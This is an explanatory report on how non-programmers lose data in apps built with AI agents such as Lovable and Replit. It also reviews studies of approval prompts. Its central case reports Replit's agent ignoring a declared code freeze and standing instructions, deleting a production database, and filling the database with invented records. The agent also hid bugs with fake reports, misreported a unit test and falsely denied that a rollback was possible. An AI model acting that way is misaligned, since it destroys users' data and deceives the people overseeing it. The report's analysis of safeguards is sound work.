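# Data loss among non-programmers who build apps with AI agents

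## App-building agents, their users and what can be lost

An app-building agent is an AI system on a hosted platform that writes, runs and publishes an app from instructions in ordinary language. Two of the best-known platforms are Lovable, which a Swedish company launched in November 2024, and Replit, an American service founded in 2016. Customers describe what they want in a chat window, look at the result and ask for changes. The agent does the programming, even after the owner has published the app and other people rely on it.

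Apps that non-programmers build with AI agents hold data such as orders, appointments, staff rotas and membership lists. An agent that can change an app can, in some set-ups, also delete its stored data or prepare a change that deletes it later. A programmer can read the agent's command before it runs, but many customers of app-building platforms can't, and they may not know how to restore a backup either. Neither the platforms nor any public body seems to publish a count of these losses, so the evidence consists of product documentation, individual cases and research on related questions.

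### A salon's booking page

Suppose the owner of a hair salon wants clients to book online. She asks Lovable for a page where clients can pick a stylist and a time, leave a phone number and optionally upload a photo of the haircut they want. The agent writes code for a frontend and a backend. The frontend includes the calendar, buttons and form, and runs in the client's browser. The backend runs on a server and stores the data that must remain after the browser closes. Lovable lists bookings and file uploads among the features that need a backend, and the agent either turns one on or asks the owner first, depending on a setting.

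The backend contains a database, which works much like a set of spreadsheets. For a booking form, Lovable creates a table and saves each submission as a row, so the salon gets one row per appointment, with columns for the name, phone number, stylist and time. The photos go into file storage next to the database, and if clients can sign in, their accounts go into a third service. Lovable warns that an owner who removes the database also permanently deletes the accounts, the files and the database's own backups.

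Once the owner publishes the page and clients start booking, it is a live app, and the database holding their appointments is a production database. Programmers usually build and test against a separate development database full of made-up entries, so a mistake there doesn't damage real data. Lovable's built-in backend uses one database for both purposes. The owner can try out a new feature in a draft, but every draft uses the same database as the published app, and so do any edits she makes to records by hand.

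Replit keeps the development and production databases almost completely separate. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can change the development database but can only read the production one, through a copy that lags slightly behind. Explaining why the separation is incomplete requires two terms that non-programmers rarely meet.

A database's schema is its tables, their columns and the rules on them. A migration is a set of commands that changes the schema and sometimes moves or deletes data. The guide to Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for web applications, suggests thinking of each migration as a new version of the database. Migrations are routine because almost any new feature needs one.

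Suppose the salon owner asks Replit's agent to rename the "phone" column "mobile". The agent renames it in the development database, and her clients' numbers are unaffected. When she next publishes, Replit applies the structural changes to the production database as well. A renamed column can look like one column deleted and another added when software compares the old and new structures, so Replit asks her on the publishing screen which it was. If she does not confirm the rename, Replit drops the data. A change the agent prepared has then emptied a column in the production database, which the agent never touched. Replit does flag changes that could remove data, let the owner test the app against a migrated copy and wait for her approval, which helps if she understands the question.

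Lovable handles the same request differently. By default, its agent refuses to drop or rename a table or column in the live database. Instead, it adds a new column, copies the numbers into it and keeps the old one. Netlify, a web-hosting company, recommends a fuller version of this method to programmers, called "expand and contract", in which they remove the old column once no code depends on it. The app's owner can turn off this restriction in her Lovable settings. The agent then either makes the change without asking or shows her the commands in SQL, the language of databases, and waits for her approval. A request for permission before the agent acts is called an approval prompt.

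The changes that Lovable lists as refused are changes to the database structure. Deleting rows, such as every appointment in March, would leave the structure unchanged and is not on the list. The table shows what each agent can reach by default.

| Part of the salon's app | Lovable's agent | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Writes and changes it | Writes and changes it |
| Made-up test bookings | No separate database for them | Can change them |
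| Real bookings | Works in the database that holds them; can add rows on request | Can read a copy, cannot change them |
| Structure of the live database | Adds to it; refuses to drop or rename | Prepares changes, which take effect when the owner publishes |

The risk to the clients' photos is less certain. The agent writes the code that saves them, and presumably any code that deletes them, so a bad change could probably affect them too.

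Two kinds of saved copy can keep a bad change from causing permanent data loss. A checkpoint is a saved state of a project that the user can return to, and what it includes differs by platform. According to Replit's *Database* guide, for instance, users who roll back to a checkpoint must select "Database" as an additional option to restore the data along with the code. A backup is a copy of the data, kept so that someone can restore it if the original is lost. Replit offers scheduled backups only on paid plans, according to its *Data recovery*. A non-programmer who has seen a "Rollback" button may well assume that they have both checkpoints and backups.

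These terms confuse some owners. In *Development Database?*, a thread on a Replit user forum, someone with a published app noticed that the label "Development Database" had appeared above data that real users relied on, and asked where the production database was. The app did not have a separate one yet, because Replit's older infrastructure used a single database for both purposes and the company was still rolling out the split. Another participant said they felt nervous whenever the agent changed a database containing live data. In another thread, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a newcomer who had built and published an app with the agent sensibly asked, before updating it, whether the update would overwrite the production data. It is not possible to tell from these threads how many owners never ask this question.

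### Who counts as a non-programmer user

A non-programmer user is a person who owns and directs such an app but cannot read its code or database commands well enough to judge them. What this person does is usually called vibe coding, but that term is too loose to define the group. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined it in early 2025 for a style of work in which people "see stuff, say stuff, run stuff", as quoted in Tribune Online's *Vibe coding*. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) defines it more formally as a way of developing software in which a person and a generative AI create it together through dialogue in natural language. The developer no longer writes exact instructions; the AI infers what the developer probably meant. This definition covers professional engineers as well as the salon owner.

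*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from complete reliance on the AI to responsible collaboration with it. Complete reliance matters most for data loss. At that end, vibe coding means instructing an AI to build software and judging the result by how it behaves, without reading the code. This is a decent way to check whether a calendar works but a poor way to check a database migration, because the booking page can look the same after the migration drops a column that no screen displays. Meske and colleagues list "black box codebases" and "responsibility gaps" among the risks of vibe coding, and both are greatest when nobody involved can read the code.

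Job titles are a poor guide to who can predict what a command will do to stored data. Jason Lemkin, the technology investor whose database Replit's agent deleted in July 2025, has spent years around software companies. He still counts as a non-programmer user, because knowing how software firms make money does not mean knowing which records a delete command will remove.

A clinician who builds a rota tool for a ward is a less clear case. Ong and colleagues are clinicians with what they call a range of programming expertise, and they write for colleagues who have little or none. They present Lovable and Replit as the beginner-friendly option and sort the tools clinicians build into tiers by intended use and audience. A personal tool without patient data belongs in the lowest tier, where the main safeguard is the builder's testing and judgement. A team's scheduling tool belongs one tier up,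 where a second person should review its logic, a named person should maintain it, and the relevant IT or information governance team should know it exists.

The clinician can see at a glance that the rota has double-booked the night shift. But if she cannot tell from the migration whether an update will erase last year's shifts, she is a non-programmer user, however expert she is on the ward. The second reviewer can catch the problem only if they can read the migration. Another nurse or doctor who checks the rota's logic would miss it too. Ong and colleagues also warn that beginners may grow confident in a tool while problems they cannot see accumulate, which suggests that the builder's sense of being in control is weak evidence that she is.

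Some developers have also stopped reading the code, which is no longer unusual. Meske and colleagues cite the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which reported that a quarter of the start-ups in its Winter 2025 intake had codebases that were 95% AI-generated. Kyle Daigle, the chief operating officer of the code-hosting company GitHub, said in an interview with Bhatia, in *‘We see more developers building and pushing way more projects’*, that developers who use coding agents still need to understand deeply what they are building and how the pieces fit. Some developers will ignore that advice, and when they approve a migration without reading it, they are in no better position than the salon owner.

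She still falls outside the definition because not checking the agent's work is a habit she can drop. She can stop and read a command that looks odd, and if data disappears she can work out what happened from the logs, whereas the salon owner has to ask the agent. How much this difference protects data in practice is an empirical question, and the answer should not be built into the definition.

The developer's case also shows that a person's ability to supervise an agent depends on the change being made. A web designer who reads page layouts fluently but has never written a database command can supervise a new colour scheme but not a database migration. When considering data loss, she should therefore be grouped with the salon owner.

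### How many there are

Nobody has counted non-programmer users in this sense. The platforms publish figures for accounts, projects and visits, but these measure slightly different things, and nearly all are the companies' own claims.

Lovable's last user count is almost a year old. Çıtak (2025), in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*, reported the company's claim that it was approaching 8 million users in November 2025, when users were building 100,000 new products a day. Since then Lovable has tended to report projects rather than users. Announcing its latest funding round in August 2026, it claimed more than 60 million projects since launch and over 900 million visits a month to apps built on the platform. Verna, the company's head of growth, gives the newest figures in *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, with 1.2 million new projects a week and more than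 one billion monthly visits. That is about 170,000 projects a day, roughly 70% more than in November 2025, if "products" and "projects" mean the same thing. Many of these projects are surely experiments that nobody visits, so the visit count is better evidence that a good number of the apps are live.

Replit claims far more users, over 50 million, according to Mitra's *Replit’s Next Billion-Dollar Opportunity* (2026). That total probably includes a great many people who came to program, because Replit was a place to write code in a browser for years before it had an agent. TrendWatching's *Mass Builders* (2026) gives 6 million users for a third platform, Emergent.

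The share of users who do not program is even harder to establish. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which draws on usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 and a user survey from May 2026, states that 80% of the people building on the platform are in self-identified non-technical roles. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* notes that the data are self-reported and unaudited. The data also describe roles, which do not show whether someone can program. A founder may have written software for ten years, and a designer may read some code but no SQL. Applying the 80% to the user count from late 2025 would imply around six million people in non-technical roles on Lovable alone, but the two figures come from different dates and may not count the same people. The only available figure for Replit is that 58% of users are not engineers. It appears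 in *Replit Bets On Non-Coders*, in the newsletter rokosbas, and deserves little weight because its origin is unclear.

A survey from outside the platforms gives a much lower share. In May 2026, the research firm Centiment surveyed 818 US workers for Zapier, which sells software for connecting apps. All of them had built or deployed a working tool for their job with AI in the previous year. About a third did not come from a technical background, according to the account carried by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. The sampling helps explain the gap between a third and 80%. The survey screened for users of AI coding tools and gave Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as examples, which programmers favour, while Lovable sells to people who want to avoid code. According to Zapier's own page, more than half of the respondents with no formal programming background were making tools for customers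 or the general public, and such apps are likely to hold other people's data.

Better numbers may come from the analyst firm SlashData, which began tracking "builders" in 2026, as Bollmann-Dodd announced. The firm uses the term for people without a traditional developer background who make applications with AI. For now, non-programmer users probably number in the millions, but it is not known how many of them run a live app with records they would miss.

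### Four different harms

News coverage tends to treat all failures of these apps as one problem. Tribune Online's explainer, for example, groups security, privacy, reliability and agent errors together as places where vibe coding breaks. The salon's owner could suffer at least four different harms, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Data loss means that data is gone or can't be recovered in time to be useful. Timing matters to a small business. If a salon's Saturday appointments disappear on Friday night and are restored on Monday, they come back too late to use, even though the database is complete again. Data loss is narrower than destructive action, which means anything that removes or overwrites data or code, even if someone can undo it. For example, a deletion that the owner reverses within a minute is a destructive action but not data loss.

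Data exposure lets outsiders read the data but leaves every row in place, so restoring a backup does not help. Lovable sets the access rules on a form's table so that visitors can submit an entry but cannot read, change or delete one. If an app lacked such rules, a stranger could collect every client's phone number, and the owner would see nothing wrong.

With broken code, unlike data loss, the data is safe but the app cannot use it. The two problems often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them in reports. Atlas, a tool that checks migrations before they run, flags a dropped column both as a destructive change, because the column's contents are deleted, and as an incompatible one, because any program that still uses the column will fail. Restoring the old code fixes the incompatibility but does not recover the contents.

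Invented data, the strangest of the four, can get in innocently, since agents and owners fill a new app with sample entries to see how it looks. In some set-ups, Replit offers to copy development data into the new production database when the app is first published, and warns that this data can include test accounts and sample records. If a salon's list contains eleven real bookings and forty invented ones, nothing has been lost, but the owner can no longer trust the list. An agent may also invent facts about the state of the system. After the deletion in July 2025, Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which was false, according to Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*. If he had believed it, he could have permanently lost data that was recoverable.

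Several of these problems look the same to the salon owner, who opens the booking page and finds it empty. A migration may have deleted the rows, or the rows may be intact but the new code uses the wrong column name. The app may also have lost its connection to the database. For example, on 8 June 2026 Replit shut down old databases that copied apps had been sharing with their originals, and it has a repair guide for owners whose published apps stopped working or lost access to their data. A programmer would query the database directly and know within minutes what had gone wrong. The salon owner will most likely tell the agent that the bookings have disappeared and ask it to fix the page. If the agent responds by replacing the old table with a new one, it can delete bookings that were still intact.

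## The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database on Replit in July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the technology investor, also came back to his app and found that its database appeared to be empty. His is probably the best-known case of this kind. It is unusually well documented because he posted about the project on X almost daily, with screenshots of his chats with Replit's agent. However, The Stack (2025) pointed out that he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The public record is limited to what he chose to post and Replit's replies.

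Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses. Fortune calls him both a software engineer and a tech entrepreneur, but his own words support only the second description. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he cites a rule that "my CTO taught me", never to touch the production database. In its account of the episode, SaaStr asks whether vibe coding "without a developer" is ready for commercial use.

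### Nine days of building

Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that Lemkin gave himself about 30 days to build a working app. Fast Company, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reported that the app was to be a front end for a database of business contacts. He was delighted at first. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours, and by day seven he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) also reports that he was charged $607.70 in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan, and wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

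Gil recounts that by day four, the agent was changing the app on its own to fix bugs, producing false reports and overwriting real database entries with made-up ones. Day four was 13 July, by the count in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. On day eight, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, an automatic check that one part of a program works.

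The invented people therefore came before the deletion, by about four days according to Gil. Some retellings have since merged the two events. The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent. Can you undo what it did?*, written a year later, says in its account of the deletion that the agent generated fake user records "to hide its mistake". Lemkin, however, had complained that fake data hid bugs.

The often-repeated figure of 4,000 fictional people is harder to date because it comes from a LinkedIn video that The Register describes without giving a date. The podcast 20VC (2025) published an episode with Lemkin on the morning of 17 July. If the video is a clip from that episode, Lemkin was talking about the fictional people before he lost the database.

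Lemkin's main protection was a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code. Software companies often declare one just before a launch, and can enforce it by withdrawing people's permission to make changes. Lemkin declared his in the chat. He also had a directive in replit.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the directive prohibited changes without his explicit permission and required the agent to show him every proposed change first.

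The chat message and the file were only text for the agent to process, so the agent could write to the database as easily during the freeze as before it. Lemkin had some warning of this. He wrote on 18 July that he had gone back to work the previous morning despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes".

It isn't clear how often Lemkin repeated the freeze order. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, while The Register links the eleven warnings to the fictional people. Lemkin's remark that he told the agent eleven times "not to do this" fits either version.

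### The deletion and the recovery

The agent most likely deleted the data on day eight, Thursday 17 July. In a post the next morning, labelled day nine, Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had greatly improved the app's core pages "yesterday" and that the agent had then deleted the production database. Some outlets date the deletion to day nine, which is when he discovered it. According to the essay *I destroyed months of your work in seconds*, he woke up on 18 July to find his entries gone.

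The agent did not at first report deleting anything. In a message quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, it said that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in, that the database now appeared empty and that something had cleared the data in between. It named a command it had run itself, "npm run db:push", only in later replies.

In that command, "npm run" starts a script saved in the project, and "db:push" is a common name for a script that changes the database to match the schema written in the code. Such a script doesn't necessarily delete anything, but if the database contains a table that isn't in the code's schema, the script may delete that table and all its rows. The press accounts do not explain why this run emptied Lemkin's database.

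According to the agent, the deletion affected records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. SaaStr's account and nearly every report repeat these numbers, which seem to come from the agent's reply. Lemkin was in a position to notice if they were badly wrong, so they are probably about right.

The agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible had two parts: that the feature did not cover databases, and that the agent had destroyed every version. Later on 18 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked after all. (The Register dates this post to 19 July, perhaps because of time zones.)

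Accounts differ on who restored the data. Gil writes that Lemkin retrieved it himself, and Fortune that he recovered it "manually". Fast Company's exclusive on the views of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, credited Replit. These accounts are compatible if Lemkin or someone on his team started the rollback and Replit's system carried it out, which is the most natural reading of Lemkin's post. He announced the recovery two days before Masad's public statement. However, Masad said he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning to offer help, so Replit's staff may have assisted. Hackaday wrongly claimed that Replit had no rollback feature.

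Replit's database rollback feature was about two months old. Neon (2025), which supplied Replit's databases, described it at its launch in May. Each checkpoint recorded the state of the database as well as the code, and Neon typically kept the database's history for up to seven days. When a user rolled back, Replit asked Neon for a "branch", in effect a copy of the database as it stood at the checkpoint, and replaced the current database with it. Lemkin did not describe his steps, but his rollback probably worked this way. If so, he had about a week before the history he needed might expire.

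Lemkin recovered the records within about a day, so the deletion only came close to causing data loss. How much was at stake is also debatable. Lemkin called the database a production database, but heise online reports that it held real data in what he described as a demo app, and The Stack found "production" a rather grand word for a quickly built pet project. heise online also reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but according to SaaStr's account, 100 hours was the time he had already spent building, and much of that work presumably survived.

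### Why "I panicked" explains little

Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when it saw an empty database. This explanation is weak evidence of what happened. A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the conversation so far. If a user asks why the model ran a command, it can draw on the messages and commands in the chat, but it has no log of the computation that led to the choice. People often write "I panicked" after a serious mistake, so it is a likely reply whether or not anything like panic took place.

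The agent's false statement about the rollback has a similar explanation. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time it is given the same prompt. The agent did not have access to the right internal documentation, according to Masad, so it made a confident guess.

Lemkin's questions also shaped the agent's answers. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent said yes, repeating his wording almost exactly. When he asked it to rate the damage out of 100, it answered 95. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin also had it write an apology letter to Replit's support team. By then the conversation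 was full of blame, so a remorseful reply was the obvious continuation. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea.

The agent's confession that it had destroyed months of work seems exaggerated, since Lemkin had been building for nine days. The phrase may refer to the contacts themselves, because JikGuard's *Bad vibes* mentions months of curated executive records.

Some of the confession's other claims can be checked. Replit could check its logs to see whether the agent ran "db:push", and Masad confirmed that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database. Nothing comparable supports the agent's stated motive, and the order of events is also puzzling. The agent said it saw empty results and then ran the command that wiped the data. If the results really were empty, either the data was already gone or the agent was looking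 in the wrong place, and the confession doesn't show which.

Masad promised a postmortem, a written investigation of the failure. One based on the logs could settle the question. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, published later that month, mainly covers new features.

### What Lemkin would have had to know

To foresee the danger, Lemkin needed to know that the preview, where he tried out changes, used the same database as the published app. According to SaaStr's account, he never imagined this. When people asked why he had let the agent touch production data, he answered that he hadn't given it permission and didn't know it had any.

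According to Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Replit started with a single database shared between development and production because it made changes simpler. On Replit's forum, users were asking for separate databases as early as January 2025, and one had connected a free outside database to get that separation. These users noticed the problem because they already expected an app to have more than one database. Lemkin apparently expected this too, but assumed that Replit had set it up.

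Lemkin also needed to know that telling an agent to stop doesn't remove its ability to act. Someone used to office work may not expect this, because an employee who reads "NO MORE CHANGES" will normally comply, and a manager rarely has to restrict their access as well. On 20 July, two days after discovering the deletion, Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. He also found that Replit couldn't guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database.

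After the deletion, Lemkin needed to know that a rollback would restore the data. Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback reversed database changes, so The Stack has some grounds for blaming him for not reading the manual. But the same passage described the rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", and a careful reader who thought he had lost a separate production database could easily conclude that it would not help him. To interpret the guide correctly, Lemkin had to know that there was only one database, which he had not realized at the start.

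Lemkin relied on the agent, which gave him the wrong answer. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim, but someone facing their first deletion has no particular reason to.

### Replit's response

Masad replied publicly on 20 July, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying it should never have been possible. He announced several changes and promised Lemkin a refund. Lemkin answered "Mega improvements - love it!" and, according to Gil, decided to keep using the agent although he had lost some trust in it.

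The main change was to give each app separate development and production databases. Replit first offered this as a beta for new apps, and heise online reported that all users would get it automatically within weeks. Masad said his team had worked over the weekend to start the rollout, but Replit's *Safe Vibe Coding*, which appears to date from the May launch, already mentions the separation. Lemkin wrote that Replit had been promising improvements "soon".

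Masad also pointed to Replit's backups and a one-click restore of the whole project. The improvements listed in SaaStr's account include stronger checkpoints that capture the state of the database, although Neon had already described such checkpoints in May. Replit also said it would make the agent search the company's documentation, so that it could point users to a rollback instead of denying that one existed. This change was probably more useful for someone in Lemkin's position.

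Separating the databases also made recovery harder. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback no longer restores the production database. That now requires a point-in-time restore, which returns the database to its exact contents at a chosen moment. A rollback, which apparently recovered Lemkin's data, would not be enough on its own today.

In response to the complaints about code freezes, Masad promised a mode for planning and chat only, which Replit later released as Plan Mode. According to Replit's announcement, listed on PulseAugur, users can discuss ideas and outline tasks with the agent in this mode without starting any changes to the code. Unlike an instruction typed into the chat, a mode can restrict what the agent is able to do. SaaStr doubts that Plan Mode is a true code freeze, and the doubt is reasonable because the restriction ends as soon as the owner switches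 back to building.

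## Can a user who cannot read code supervise the agent?

Unlike Lemkin's code freeze, an approval prompt can block a command until the user answers, and many coding tools for programmers already work this way. It seems reasonable to expect the same of an app-building platform, so that the agent asks a client list's owner before deleting it.

The case for approval prompts depends on four premises:

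1. The agent pauses before a destructive action.
2. The prompt describes accurately what will happen.
3. The user understands the description.
4. The user refuses when refusal is right.

A programmer can make up for a vague prompt by reading the command underneath it. The salon owner can't, so she needs all four conditions to hold at once.

### When the agent pauses

A tool can pause before a destructive action only if it can recognize one. Many coding tools compare the text of each command with a list of patterns, such as "rm", the usual command for deleting files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, such filters contributed to the problem because they matched the wording of a command and ignored its effect. An agent that cannot run "rm" can delete the same file with a line of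 Python. The reports concern files and mostly involve programmers' tools, but data in a database can also be destroyed in several ways. In SQL, "DELETE" removes rows, "TRUNCATE" empties a table, and an ordinary "UPDATE" can replace every phone number with a blank.

A prompt also covers only what the agent does itself. Suppose the salon owner asks for a feature that clears out old appointments every night. The agent writes the code, she publishes it, and at midnight the app deletes the rows while no agent is running. If the code treats every appointment before today as old, she loses her record of past visits without seeing a prompt.

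Sometimes no single step looks dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Something similar could happen with a database. An agent could create a new bookings table, connect the booking page to it and ask to delete the old table, correctly describing it as unused even though it holds all the existing appointments.

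### Three wordings of one request

Suppose the agent does pause, and the action is to delete the phone column from the salon's client table. The platform could word the prompt in at least three ways:

- "ALTER TABLE clients DROP COLUMN phone;"
- "Update the database structure?"
- "This erases 3,000 customer phone numbers."

The SQL is exact, and a programmer would stop at "DROP". The owner will probably recognize "phone" and little else. Even the programmer cannot tell how many phone numbers the column holds without running another query. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares the designs of approval prompts, most prompts in commercial tools are a raw command on a single line.

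The prompt "Update the database structure?" is accurate but nearly useless, because it describes both adding an empty column and deleting one full of data. In the same comparison, a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user essentially guessing, and the more specific wording is only slightly better. It may even do harm, because an owner who has approved a dozen harmless updates with the same wording has learned to approve the next one.

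The owner can judge the third wording, since she knows what she uses the phone numbers for. The platform can produce the figure by counting the filled-in rows, and the column's name usually shows what it contains. The wording could still raise a false alarm if the agent has already copied the numbers into a new "mobile" column, because deleting the old one would then lose nothing. She would also need to know whether she can get the numbers back. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that prompts make the consequences and reversibility of an action clearer, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, all of them software practitioners. The salon owner presumably needs this information more than they do.

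Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every participant decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, involving email, cloud documents and purchasing.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
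|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether stating the consequence helps beyond that. After statistical adjustment, the consequence statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. A log of SQL commands would be much harder for the salon owner to understand than a log of emails, so a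 stated consequence might help her more than it helped these volunteers, though nobody seems to have tested that. Even with the best of the four prompts, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### What non-programmers check

Besides prompting, owners look at the app after each change, and several studies describe how. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) offers the most direct comparison across experience levels. It surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professional developers. Non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking AI-generated code before using it, while about 45% of the professionals reported always checking it. Less experienced people were also more likely to respond to an error by prompting the AI again than by debugging.

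The non-developers and the other two groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, including its flaws, and Fawzy and colleagues describe the result as a "perception–action gap". The survey measures what people say they do, and the groups are not sharply separated. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could match across two questionnaires four weeks apart, a quarter chose a different experience group the second time, but only one moved between non-developer and professional.

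*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites evidence that novices may rely on plain-language explanations and visible results, whereas experienced developers prefer to inspect the code. Automated tests are a poor substitute for inspecting the code because they can be ill-suited to non-technical users, and when the AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence that the code works.

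*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher with no programming background, had Google's tool build an app for managing school trips. The tool took about seven minutes, but testing took more than 24 hours of work, which she shared with her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist. She tested how the app behaved, and he examined the tables and queries. The app had a button that displayed the SQL behind each query, which they call "completely irrelevant" for people who do not develop databases. Most salon owners have no database specialist to examine the tables and queries for them.

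A user who checks an app by running it and looking at the result can miss serious errors, even in a simple program. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three AI models write 450 small programs for construction safety, such as calculators for fall clearance, using prompts that imitated a safety manager, a foreman and a labourer. About 85% of the programs ran, and about 45% of those gave wrong or unsafe results with no sign of trouble. The study used small models from 2024 and 2025, involved no real builders and relied on another AI model for much of the grading, so the 45% figure is weak evidence of how often today's agents make such errors.

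Visible errors can also lead to trouble. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat as debugging prompts. Each paste was a request for another change. If the agent can write to a live database, it may make dozens of unreviewed changes while the owner is trying to fix one button.

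*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether a good explanation can replace reading the code. Ten marketing and sales professionals without programming experience judged an AI's answers to eight data-analysis tasks. They saw a plain-language explanation of each analysis, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment. No flaw was found by every participant, and some serious ones went entirely unnoticed.

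Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, which they would surely have considered in their own work. This is a worrying sign for data loss, because every sentence in a description of a migration can be correct while the description leaves out the column it drops. In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu broke the explanations into numbered steps, and eight of nine people caught a fairly simple error that five of ten had caught before. When they added technical alternatives to each step, four of nine caught it, although the alternatives seemed to help with some other tasks.

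Much of this fits research that predates AI coding agents. In a 2011 survey of research on end-user programming (programming by people who need a result for their own work), Ko and colleagues described professionals as cautious in their testing and end users as overconfident. Unlike people who build apps with an agent, those end users had at least written their own spreadsheet formulas.

Much has been written about vibe coding, but it offers little evidence about non-programmers. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that 78% of the sources it examined on this question were oriented towards novices or non-programmers, yet it could report no finding on how they differ from experts. *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed videos, none of which showed a non-programmer. *Good Vibrations?*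 (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) drew on 134 social media posts, their comments and 11 interviews, mainly with developers, and found that trust in the AI helps people stay absorbed in the work. An owner who enjoys being absorbed has a reason not to stop for a careful review.

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) describes an experiment on a platform that hid all code from participants, whose computer science achievement still predicted how well they did. Programmers may therefore have an advantage beyond being able to read a command, perhaps because they know what to ask for and what could go wrong.

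### How often people refuse

In 2012, when Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions, and 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Hossain and colleagues cite this study alongside later research showing that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design, so a better design could raise these figures. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents add a difficulty phones did not have, because the user has to judge whether a command belongs to the task they set as well as what it will do.

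The largest recent figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes people make. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

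Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". The company had an interest in the result because it was announcing an automatic reviewer to replace the prompts. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. Still, their work was a coding study, and an owner who can't read commands is unlikely to do better with the same prompts.

Non-programmers refuse far more often when the prompts are readable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited US adults who did not work in the software industry and had them supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, all described in plain language, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of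 the unrequested ones, and 12 of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

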